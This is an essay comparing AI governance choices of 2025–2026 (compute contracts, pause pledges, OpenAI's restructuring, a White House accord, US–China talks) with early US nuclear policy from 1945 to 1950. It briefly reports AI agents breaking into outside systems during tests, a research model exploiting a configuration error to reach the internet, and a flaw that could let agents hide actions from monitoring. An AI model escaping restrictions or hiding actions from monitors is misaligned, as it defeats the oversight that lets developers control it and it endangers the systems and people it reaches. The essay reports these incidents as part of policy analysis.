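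A developer can reallocate its compute within days. It can't recover the safety research it failed to do last year, but it can divide its compute differently next year, unless it has already committed the revenue it needs from the chips.

Long contracts create such commitments. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. Two months later, OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with Amazon. These contracts leave OpenAI free to decide how to use the chips, but the need to pay limits its choices.

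Suppose a developer has to cover its whole compute bill from customers, and earns two dollars for each dollar of compute spent serving them. It must use half its chips for customers and can divide the rest between stronger models and safety. If competition lowers revenue to $1.25 per dollar of compute, it must use 80% for customers, which leaves 20% for both. A superhuman adviser might recommend giving safety 30% of the chips, but the developer could no longer afford to unless investors paid the difference or its compute supplier agreed to new terms. A supplier that has borrowed to build the data centres will be reluctant to agree.

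Governments also influence where compute goes. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States still allows some chip sales to China under licence, including Nvidia's H200. A government can quickly cut off remote access to a chip but can't easily recover one that a company has shipped abroad. If officials expect much better advice later, renting out remote access is therefore the safer way to share compute until then.

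### A pledge to pause, and the pauses

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The reasoning is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may simply overtake it. But if three companies are close together and all follow Anthropic's new rule, none has a significant lead, so none pauses, even if all would prefer a joint pause.

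In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the statement did not call for a pause, and its signatories disagreed about what should happen next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis.

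OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work that summer, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks where the training was intended for deployment. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer reinforces what works. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and said in a post on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

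OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause was broader and covered training, evaluation and other uses of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, with internet access blocked.

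The public learned on 23 October that OpenAI had restarted frontier AI training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Engineers can check whether a reported escape route works, but it was much harder to check whether the repairs made it safe to resume. The report does not show whether OpenAI asked an AI system about that.

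OpenAI both set the condition for restarting and judged whether it had been met. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but as of October they had not verified the fixes.

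The September pause was a forced decision. OpenAI had to choose within days at most, because continued training might have led to another escape. AI systems may already have been able to advise well on some of the technical questions, but OpenAI had little reason to trust its own models on whether to keep training them just after one had evaded a restriction. A rival's model might have been more impartial, though OpenAI would still have needed evidence that it was good at such decisions. The choice did not require exceptional wisdom, because OpenAI could end an unnecessary pause a week later but might have been unable to undo the damage from an escape.

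Some critics suspect that calls for slower development serve the companies' commercial interests. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher, finds the timing "very suspicious" because cheap Chinese models with published weights are undercutting American ones, though she thinks the companies' safety concerns are real. The Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that such models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A two-week pause would use up just over a tenth of that lead.

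A company that pauses its own training bears this loss itself, so the summer's pauses are better evidence of real concern than calls for rules that would also restrain competitors. The evidence is not conclusive, because OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to pause after its agents broke into another company.

### Who owns OpenAI

OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit that controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

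The new structure changed who would benefit if AI became enormously profitable. OpenAI had previously capped investors' returns, with the non-profit entitled to everything above the caps. The restructuring gave investors ordinary shares with no cap. The Foundation gave up its claim to the excess in return for its shareholding and a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It had far better legal advice than the Russians who sold their vouchers, but like them it had to decide without knowing how much its claim would be worth.

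The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before allowing the change. On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee within the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.

OpenAI's decision to restructure was not forced under the four-date test, even though AI advice on corporate governance was not yet trusted enough to settle it. The most pressing date was the end of 2025. SoftBank, a major investor, had said it might cut its planned investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by then. But OpenAI had agreed to that date as part of a deal, and missing it would not have prevented OpenAI from restructuring later.

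But if OpenAI had waited, it might have had less money for compute and fallen behind its competitors, and nobody knew how many years would pass before AI could give trustworthy advice. Those may have been good enough reasons to proceed. They were weaker reasons to settle permanently who gets the most extreme profits, because OpenAI might have raised much of the money under a temporary rule with a review date. The public documents do not show whether OpenAI, its investors or the attorneys general consulted AI systems about the terms.

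### An accord and a task force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement on AI safety. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities appear to be two names for this document. The companies agreed to four layers of control, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes:

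- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team to check that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the whole system and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

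The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this flexibility. Each company can choose its own auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might punish a company that breaks a public promise. But this choice also gives auditors a reason to please the companies that hire them. The Cato Institute later pointed out that nobody had said which agency would judge whether companies were keeping their commitments, or what would count as breaking them.

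On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, so auditors may start work before the companies have settled the standards to audit against. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027. News reports of meetings between officials and executives do not show whether either side used AI advice to choose these measures.

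The Super Intelligence Force mainly handles the government's side of this work. Trump announced the task force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reported that nobody had yet explained what authority it would have and that nothing gave it a role in enforcing the accord. Two months later, its members were agreeing on deadlines with the companies, so it had gained some practical influence without Congress passing a law.

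Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of AI models. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, one of the Force's vice-chairs will build a system for companies to warn the government early about incidents, but the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

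Trump can extend the 120 days, but some of the questions have earlier deadlines. Before the next serious incident, companies need to know whom to call, while officials could leave a permanent licensing system until later. A single deadline for all of them makes it easy to rush the questions that can wait.

The Justice Department has a separate body with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions involving AI, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains. It also advises on legislation and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

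Other voluntary agreements followed quickly. In November, six countries and ten AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which included promises to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles. Negotiations had started only two months earlier, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. This speed is some evidence that agreements don't have to take years, but only for agreements that companies can abandon without a legal penalty.

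### Laws that start later

New York's RAISE Act, a binding law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. The delay of about a year gave companies time to prepare and legislators time to amend the law, which they did in early 2026. A delayed start can therefore keep some options open while giving companies a definite date.

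Legislators can also postpone a start date as it approaches. The European Union delayed many of its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and others until August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the rules were due to apply. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money earlier than necessary and now have a reason to doubt the next deadline.

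### Washington and Beijing

At their September summit in Washington, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. They also agreed to a dialogue on AI, which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could be valuable because one country's AI agents might break into the other's infrastructure without any government ordering it. The first country would then need a quick and believable way to tell the other that the break-in was not an attack.

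An investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that much depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. Diplomats need to settle those details before the first serious incident, and nobody knows when that will be. Doing so doesn't seem to require superhuman advice. They could start with a short list of example incidents, name an office on each side, and revise both after a test call.

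Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi also called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the summit that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit included this. The agreement is about deference because it limits how far commanders may let AI decide. Without a written text, however, each government can choose what "involved" means. The word could describe an officer who has thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation or one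 who spends an hour questioning it.

None of this resembles the power-sharing bargain that MacAskill and Moorhouse propose. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers even an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident that America is ahead, but in Forethought's model a leader's confidence makes a bargain harder. Both could be true, since talking about accidents gives away very little of a lead compared with sharing power. Progress on a hotline is therefore weak evidence that a larger bargain is getting closer.

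### Who can change what

Most of these decisions are open to revision, but by different people and against different kinds of resistance.

| Decision | Who can revise it | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Division of a developer's chips | The developer | Bills that it needs customers' money to pay |
| Long data-centre contracts | The developer and supplier together | The supplier's debts and investments |
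| Rules on pausing, and the pauses themselves | Each company | Fear of falling behind competitors |
| OpenAI's ownership | The company, Foundation and shareholders, subject to the attorneys general's conditions | Investors would have to give up valuable shares |
| White House accord | The signatories, or Congress by passing a law | Possible action by the FTC, and public criticism |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Agencies and companies that have come to rely on it |
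| RAISE Act | New York's legislature and governor, or Congress by overriding it | The need for a majority |
| US-China channel and dialogue | Either government can leave, but strengthening them takes both | Distrust, including disputes over chips |

This table partly supports the deferral view, since rules that are easy to revise can be corrected later, but they preserve good options only if the people in charge choose to keep them in the meantime. If a superhuman adviser finds the White House accord inadequate in 2030, the companies could improve it at their next meeting, and Congress could replace it. The same freedom lets a company weaken its controls in 2027, before that advice is available.

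The contracts and shareholdings will probably be the hardest to undo, because later reformers would have to compensate the holders or take away their legal rights. Private negotiators settled most of the terms. The attorneys general could impose conditions on OpenAI's restructuring because a non-profit was involved, but an ordinary company can sign a ten-year chip contract without their approval.

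## Nuclear policy decisions from 1945 to 1950

Nobody can know yet which AI decisions of 2025 and 2026 will last, but historians can study the first American decisions about nuclear weapons and read many of the once-secret papers behind them. Between June 1945 and April 1950, the government dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, gave a civilian agency ownership of the materials for making more, proposed international control of atomic energy, drew up war plans that relied on atomic bombing, and committed itself to developing the hydrogen bomb. Nuclear strategy barely existed as a subject at the time. Bernard Brodie and a few others wrote about deterrence from 1946, but the best-known work, much of it at the RAND Corporation, came in the 1950s.

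### Advice on using the bomb

In May 1945, about two months before the first atomic test, Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up a committee to advise on atomic energy. He called it the Interim Committee because a permanent body would later replace it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists among its members three leaders of wartime science, officials from the Navy and the State Department, and James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state. Four physicists advised the committee: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton.

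After meeting on 31 May and 1 June, the committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb on a militarily significant target in Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Over lunch, some members had discussed a harmless demonstration, but they did not recommend one.

On 2 June, Compton told colleagues at his Chicago laboratory about the committee's findings. Nine days later, seven scientists there proposed a different course in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They predicted that America's nuclear monopoly would last only a few years, because scientists in other countries already understood the physics. They expected an arms race unless countries agreed on international control, and they thought a surprise attack on Japan would make such an agreement harder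 to reach. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other countries in an uninhabited place.

On 16 June the four physicists, as the committee's Science Panel (1945), recommended telling Russia, France and China about the work before using the bomb, and inviting suggestions for cooperation. But they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They added that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems. Franck's group had made a similar disclaimer. The government therefore had excellent advice on physics, but nobody could claim much expertise in how atomic bombs would affect relations between countries.

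The war made this decision urgent because people were dying every day and American commanders planned to invade Japan in November. Any decision to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it also had to be made before 6 August, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima. In July, President Truman told Stalin only that America had a new weapon of unusual force, though he could have said more without delaying the attack.

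### Civilian control and a promise to Britain

The Army had built the bomb, and Congress had to decide who would run the project in peacetime. The War Department supported a bill that gave military officers a large role, while Senator Brien McMahon wanted civilians in charge. Truman signed McMahon's Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave it ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. According to a staff study in Foreign Relations of the United States (1952), the President could direct the AEC to deliver weapons to the armed forces.

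The Act also stopped officials from sharing technical information with Britain, although the two countries had agreed at Quebec in 1943 to work together on the bomb. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1969), the AEC's official history, uses classified files to describe the confusion that followed, though AEC officials could amend the text.

At a White House meeting in April 1947, Secretary of War Robert Patterson said the British increasingly felt that America was not honouring its commitments. Admiral William Leahy replied that there were no agreements on sharing information. Patterson explained that most of the Quebec Agreement was still in force. Truman was certain that he had never agreed to extend the sharing of information, although he had signed an agreement on atomic cooperation with the British and Canadian prime ministers in November 1945. Hewlett and Duncan write that no one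 seemed interested when David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, tried to describe the Quebec Agreement.

Nobody had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about the agreement either. Legislators had therefore ended the sharing without a proper chance to consider what the United States had promised. They needed to find a peacetime owner for the project, but they could have decided later whether to keep sharing with Britain. In January 1947, the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb.

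### Plans for international control

In January 1946, the United Nations created a commission on atomic energy, and the United States needed a proposal to put to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee that gave most of the work to five consultants under Lilienthal. Lilienthal knew very little about atomic energy in late 1945, and Oppenheimer gave him and the other consultants a series of lectures on the subject. The consultants finished their work in less than two months.

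The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed an international authority that would own uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants. It argued that inspectors could not reliably police nationally run plants, because a plant that made fuel for power stations could also make material for bombs. Under the plan, a country that ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant's stated purpose. The United States would share its secrets in stages, beginning with those that other countries needed to judge whether the plan could work.

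The consultants were asking America to give up an advantage that it would probably lose anyway. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* compared the country's position during the transition with its likely position some years later if it abandoned international control. The Interim Committee's four physicists had given Stimson similar advice in August 1945, writing in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that national safety could depend only on making future wars impossible.

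Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added penalties for countries that broke the rules, and he insisted that no great power could veto them. Acheson disagreed, since punishing a great power would probably mean war regardless of the voting rules. Baruch also said explicitly that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working.

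Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons, then destroy all existing bombs within three months of its taking effect, and work out controls afterwards. The great powers would keep their veto. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory while America still had bombs, while Gromyko's required America to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own, which it was already trying to do.

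On 30 December, ten members of the UN commission voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Baruch had wanted a vote before the new year, when three members would leave the commission. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and the talks continued without success until the commission recommended suspending them in May 1948. An essay from History News Network argues that the US government had based its approach on an implicit American monopoly, which was not what the scientists who campaigned for international control wanted.

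### How few people knew the number

The AEC took over the Army's bombs and factories on 1 January 1947. On 3 April, Lilienthal and his fellow commissioners gave Truman a report warning that the supply of bombs was very small. They had left the number blank, and Lilienthal told him it aloud. It was probably seven. None of the bombs was assembled, and the civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up. Truman looked shocked. Two weeks later, he approved a memorandum on production and asked Lilienthal to fill in the numbers and keep the document at the AEC, because it was too sensitive even for the White House files.

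Decades later, the Department of Energy published the totals:

| Year | Warheads in the American stockpile |
| --- | --- |
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

The April 1947 figure of seven is lower than the 1946 total, perhaps because the AEC counted only bombs for which it had every part.

There was a good reason for secrecy, since Soviet leaders might have feared seven unassembled bombs less than an unknown number. As early as 15 August 1945, according to a document published by the State Department, Truman had barred officials from releasing information about the bomb's design, production or military use without his specific approval.

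But secrecy also made it hard to plan sensibly. In September 1945, air force planners sent General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, a request for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. At the time there was enough material for perhaps one or two. The planners had listed 66 Soviet cities, although they acknowledged that reliable data were extremely scarce. In the War Department's *Memorandum for Major General Lauris Norstad* (1945), Groves replied that they had asked for too many. The stockpile did not pass 123 bombs until 1949.

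Legislators had the same difficulty. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which McMahon asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. He said that only the AEC's commissioners, senior military men and a few others knew, and he thought the question of whether to tell the public was fundamental to democratic government. Without the number, a legislator could not tell whether America needed more bombs or was relying too heavily on those it had.

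### Leaving the question of use to the President

In June 1948, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Defense Secretary James Forrestal wanted the AEC to transfer its bombs to the armed forces, because he thought the people who might have to use them at short notice should also store and practise with them. Lilienthal argued that the bomb was unlike other weapons and should stay under civilian control. Truman agreed with Lilienthal in July and left the bombs with the AEC.

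Officials still had no policy on when to use the bombs. In May, the secretary of the army had asked the National Security Council (NSC), which advised the President on defence and foreign policy, to develop a position on starting atomic war. Its staff finished a draft, NSC-30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, on 10 September, during the Berlin airlift. The paper recommended against deciding in advance either to use atomic weapons in a war or not to use them. It recommended that the armed forces plan to use them, but that only the President decide whether to do so, and only when he had to.

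The staff argued mainly that nobody could predict how a war would begin, so "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster." They also feared that any sign of American reluctance would encourage a Soviet attack and frighten Western Europe, and that public debate might confront Americans with a moral question before they understood what it meant for their security. They expected the armed forces to plan to use everything they had, whatever the government decided.

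The case for waiting is weaker if the armed forces prepare for only one option in the meantime. Truman kept the legal power to decide whether to use atomic bombs. In May 1948, he asked for a war plan that did not use them, but by the end of July, Forrestal had told the planners to concentrate on the atomic plan. If Truman had decided against using the bomb in 1949, he might therefore have had no adequate alternative ready.

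In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, Allen (1948) supported the draft but warned that the public might force a reluctant president to use atomic weapons if that would save American lives. Butterworth, in *NSC Paper no. 30 on U.S. Policy on Atomic Warfare*, complained that the draft had reached his State Department office only a few hours before the deadline for comments. The NSC was free to leave open whether to use atomic weapons, but it could also have worked out how a president would get advice when the time came. Officials were still drafting a procedure for that in June 1952.

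### What bombing seventy cities would achieve

By early 1949, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, were using a war plan called Trojan. It would begin with atomic attacks on 70 Soviet urban areas over about 30 days. According to historians, these attacks would have used 133 bombs, but the United States had only 50 at the end of 1948.

Planners expected that even with these attacks, a war would be long and much like the Second World War. The historian David Holloway describes a later plan in which atomic bombing fails to stop the Soviet advance and the Western allies are too weak to hold Western Europe. The allies keep Britain and North Africa if they can, then fight their way back into Europe.

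In October 1948, Forrestal asked what the opening atomic attacks would achieve. A committee of six officers under General Hubert Harmon took more than six months to answer. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that the attacks would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, though not permanently. Of the 28 million people in the target cities, as many as 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be injured or otherwise harmed. The report concluded that this would not make the Soviet Union surrender. The bombing would confirm to most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers and strengthen their will to fight. It also would not seriously slow the first Soviet advances into Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel would soon run short.

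These estimates assumed that every planned bomb reached its target. Harmon's instructions excluded the chance that Soviet defences would stop the bombers, a question other officers were studying. Nobody had told the Joint Intelligence Committee the timing or size of the atomic attacks, so its forecast of the Soviet advance left out their effects. Harmon's committee had to combine these partial analyses as well as it could. With fuller information, the two committees could have produced one estimate that allowed for both bomber losses and the damage done by the bombers that got through.

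Harmon and colleagues still concluded that using the bomb early would have "transcending" advantages, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. They recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. This was consistent with their findings, since an attack can be useful without winning a war. But the recommendation did not settle whether the United States should rely on atomic bombing to defend Western Europe. The historian David Alan Rosenberg finds that the West relied increasingly on nuclear weapons for its defence between 1945 and 1960.

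### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and Americans detected the radioactive fallout, as Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* recounts. Franck's group had been roughly right in 1945 when it predicted that the American monopoly would last a few years. In July 1949, the CIA still thought a Soviet bomb was most likely to arrive in mid-1953.

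The test revived an old proposal for a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". An ordinary atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. In the Super, such a bomb would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and make its atoms fuse. *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Strauss, 1949) quotes an earlier report to the secretary of war in which scientists thought this approach might increase a bomb's energy a thousandfold.

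The AEC asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. The committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, and no member supported such an effort. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but thought only a full test could show whether a design worked.

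Six of the eight members present signed a majority statement. They expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs, but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. The difference comes from the way blast spreads. The radius of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows with the energy raised to the power of two-thirds:

100^(2/3) ≈ 22 and 1,000^(2/3) = 100.

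The committee could not say whether destroying a square mile would cost less with a Super than with ordinary bombs. Its members were sure that a bomb of this size would mainly kill civilians, and the majority called it a possible "weapon of genocide".

The five AEC commissioners were divided when they wrote to Truman in November. Their memorandum, in Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, and the committee's report gave him a wide range of advice:

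| Advisers | What they recommended |
| --- | --- |
| Six members of the General Advisory Committee | Never build it, whatever the Soviet Union does |
| Fermi and I. I. Rabi, the committee's other two members present | Renounce it if the Soviet Union does the same |
| Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth of the AEC | Decide against it for now, and announce the decision |
| Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss of the AEC | Raise arms control secretly with the Soviet Union, then build it if that fails and the military agrees |

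Smyth pointed out that a decision against the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He also doubted that even the wisest people could predict events, and wanted an early review if new talks on arms control failed. The economists' case for keeping options open supports him if a delay would not have let the Soviet Union get too far ahead, which was uncertain. The commissioners agreed that matching a determined Soviet effort would require vigorous action immediately, while the committee's majority doubted that the Soviet Union would have the weapon within a decade. The majority was wrong, since the Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. But its members had also argued that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union used one, and that argument could still hold even though their forecast was wrong.

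In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York describes a secret debate within the US government. Opponents of the bomb thought America had to hold back before it could persuade any other country to. Supporters thought the Soviet Union would build one sooner or later, and that giving up the bomb would make America a second-class power at best.

The commissioners wanted an early decision partly because they expected the debate to become public. McMahon's congressional committee was preparing to take up the question within weeks, and several scientists were campaigning for the bomb. The commissioners feared that leaks and speculation would mislead the public without a prompt statement from the President.

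Truman gave the question of the hydrogen bomb to Acheson, by then secretary of state, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Lilienthal. They reported to him on 31 January 1950, at a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. That day Truman announced that he had told the AEC to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb (Shutt, *Fission or Fusion*, 1991). An essay in the New York Review of Books points out that the United States could not settle the matter alone, because the Soviet government was making its own decision.

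### A strategy review after the decision

On the same day, Truman told the secretaries of state and defence to re-examine American objectives in peace and war, and the plans for achieving them, in light of the Soviet atomic bomb and a possible Soviet hydrogen bomb. This review might have been more useful before he made his decision. A group under Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, finished its report, NSC-68, on 7 April.

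Nitze's group considered continuing existing policies, withdrawing from commitments abroad, starting a preventive war, and rapidly building up the strength of the West. Its report to the National Security Council, *NSC 68*, recommended the build-up. Like Harmon's committee, the group doubted that an atomic attack would make the Soviet Union ask for peace or stop it from occupying Western Europe. The group concluded that America needed stronger conventional forces as well as more nuclear weapons.

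Truman did not immediately approve the recommendations in NSC-68. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, the report seemed likely to be forgotten until North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. American military spending then rose steeply.

### Dates set by events and dates set by choice

Events put pressure on most of these decisions, but officials often settled more than they had to, or settled it sooner.

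| Decision | Pressure from events | What officials could have done differently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using the bomb, 1945 | War with Japan and the planned invasion | Told the Soviet Union about the bomb first |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | The project needed a peacetime owner | Left the question of sharing with Britain until later |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The UN talks had begun | Kept negotiating instead of forcing a vote in December |
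| NSC-30, 1948 | The Berlin blockade | Prepared a serious plan for war without atomic bombs |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | The Soviet test and pressure from Congress | Finished the strategy review first |

The Soviet test was a good reason for the government to reconsider the hydrogen bomb, but Truman did not have to decide by 31 January. Nitze's group finished its review just over nine weeks later. Waiting for it would have carried some military risk if the Soviet Union was moving fast, and would have hurt Truman politically in Congress. But nobody yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb that would work. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the crucial idea in early 1951, and the United States tested the first full-scale device in November 1952. Research could also have continued during those nine weeks while Truman postponed the larger commitment.

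## When nuclear strategy was worked out, and what it would have changed

The best-known ideas in nuclear strategy took shape mostly between 1951 and 1961, too late to guide the decisions of 1945 to 1950. Whether officials decided before they understood the subject, and would have decided better later, depends on whether the ideas were really missing at the time and whether having them would have changed what officials did.

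### Two answers in 1946

Oppenheimer had called atomic bombs weapons for aggressors, suited to surprise and terror. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker did not need to fear retaliation. A country that destroys its enemy's cities and loses its own a few days later has gained little from surprise. Retaliation would not have to be certain, because a good chance of it would outweigh the gains of victory. The military had existed mainly to win wars, Brodie wrote, and "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

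He also wrote that this would require spreading the country's bombs, and the aircraft or rockets to carry them, over many remote sites, underground where possible and with their own communications. The armed forces would have to fight with weapons already in store, since no more could be made once the cities were in ruins. If both sides could retaliate, having more bombs would matter relatively little.

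William Borden, a former bomber pilot, reached almost the opposite conclusion in a book published the same year. According to Kirkus Reviews, he thought cities and industries had become obsolete as targets and that victory in an atomic war would depend on destroying the enemy's forces and stockpiles.

The two views lead to different arsenals. Suppose each side has 50 bombs. In Brodie's view, another 50 add little as long as enough of the first 50 would survive an attack. In Borden's view, every enemy bomb is a target, so a country needs more bombs whenever its enemy builds more.

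Officials could have read both Brodie and Borden. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), which contains Brodie's essay, circulated as a draft in February 1946, four months before Baruch presented the American plan for international control. Brodie recalled, in a passage quoted on AbeBooks, that a shorter version of the essay had appeared the year before. When the book went on sale for two dollars, Time called it the best overall job yet on the political implications of the bomb. Borden came closer to power, becoming head of staff in 1949 for McMahon's congressional committee on atomic energy, where he pressed for the hydrogen bomb.

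### Whether the bombers would survive

The Army Air Forces set up RAND in 1946 as a research project inside an aircraft company, and it became an independent organisation in 1948. RAND says it began studying in the summer of 1951 how well American bombers could still strike after an atomic attack on them. The Air Staff had asked for the work, and RAND finished the first phase in 1953.

Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) published the full analysis in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, which covered the bomber force planned for 1956 to 1961. A base near the Soviet Union shortened the flight to the target but was easier for Soviet bombers to reach. The researchers weighed this danger together with the costs of fuel, supplies and losses to enemy fighters. They favoured keeping the bombers in the United States and using foreign bases mainly to refuel them.

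The more general idea behind this work is the difference between being able to strike first and being able to strike second, after absorbing an attack. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that only a force that could strike second would deter a surprise attack. He listed six hurdles for such a force. It had to:

- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents;
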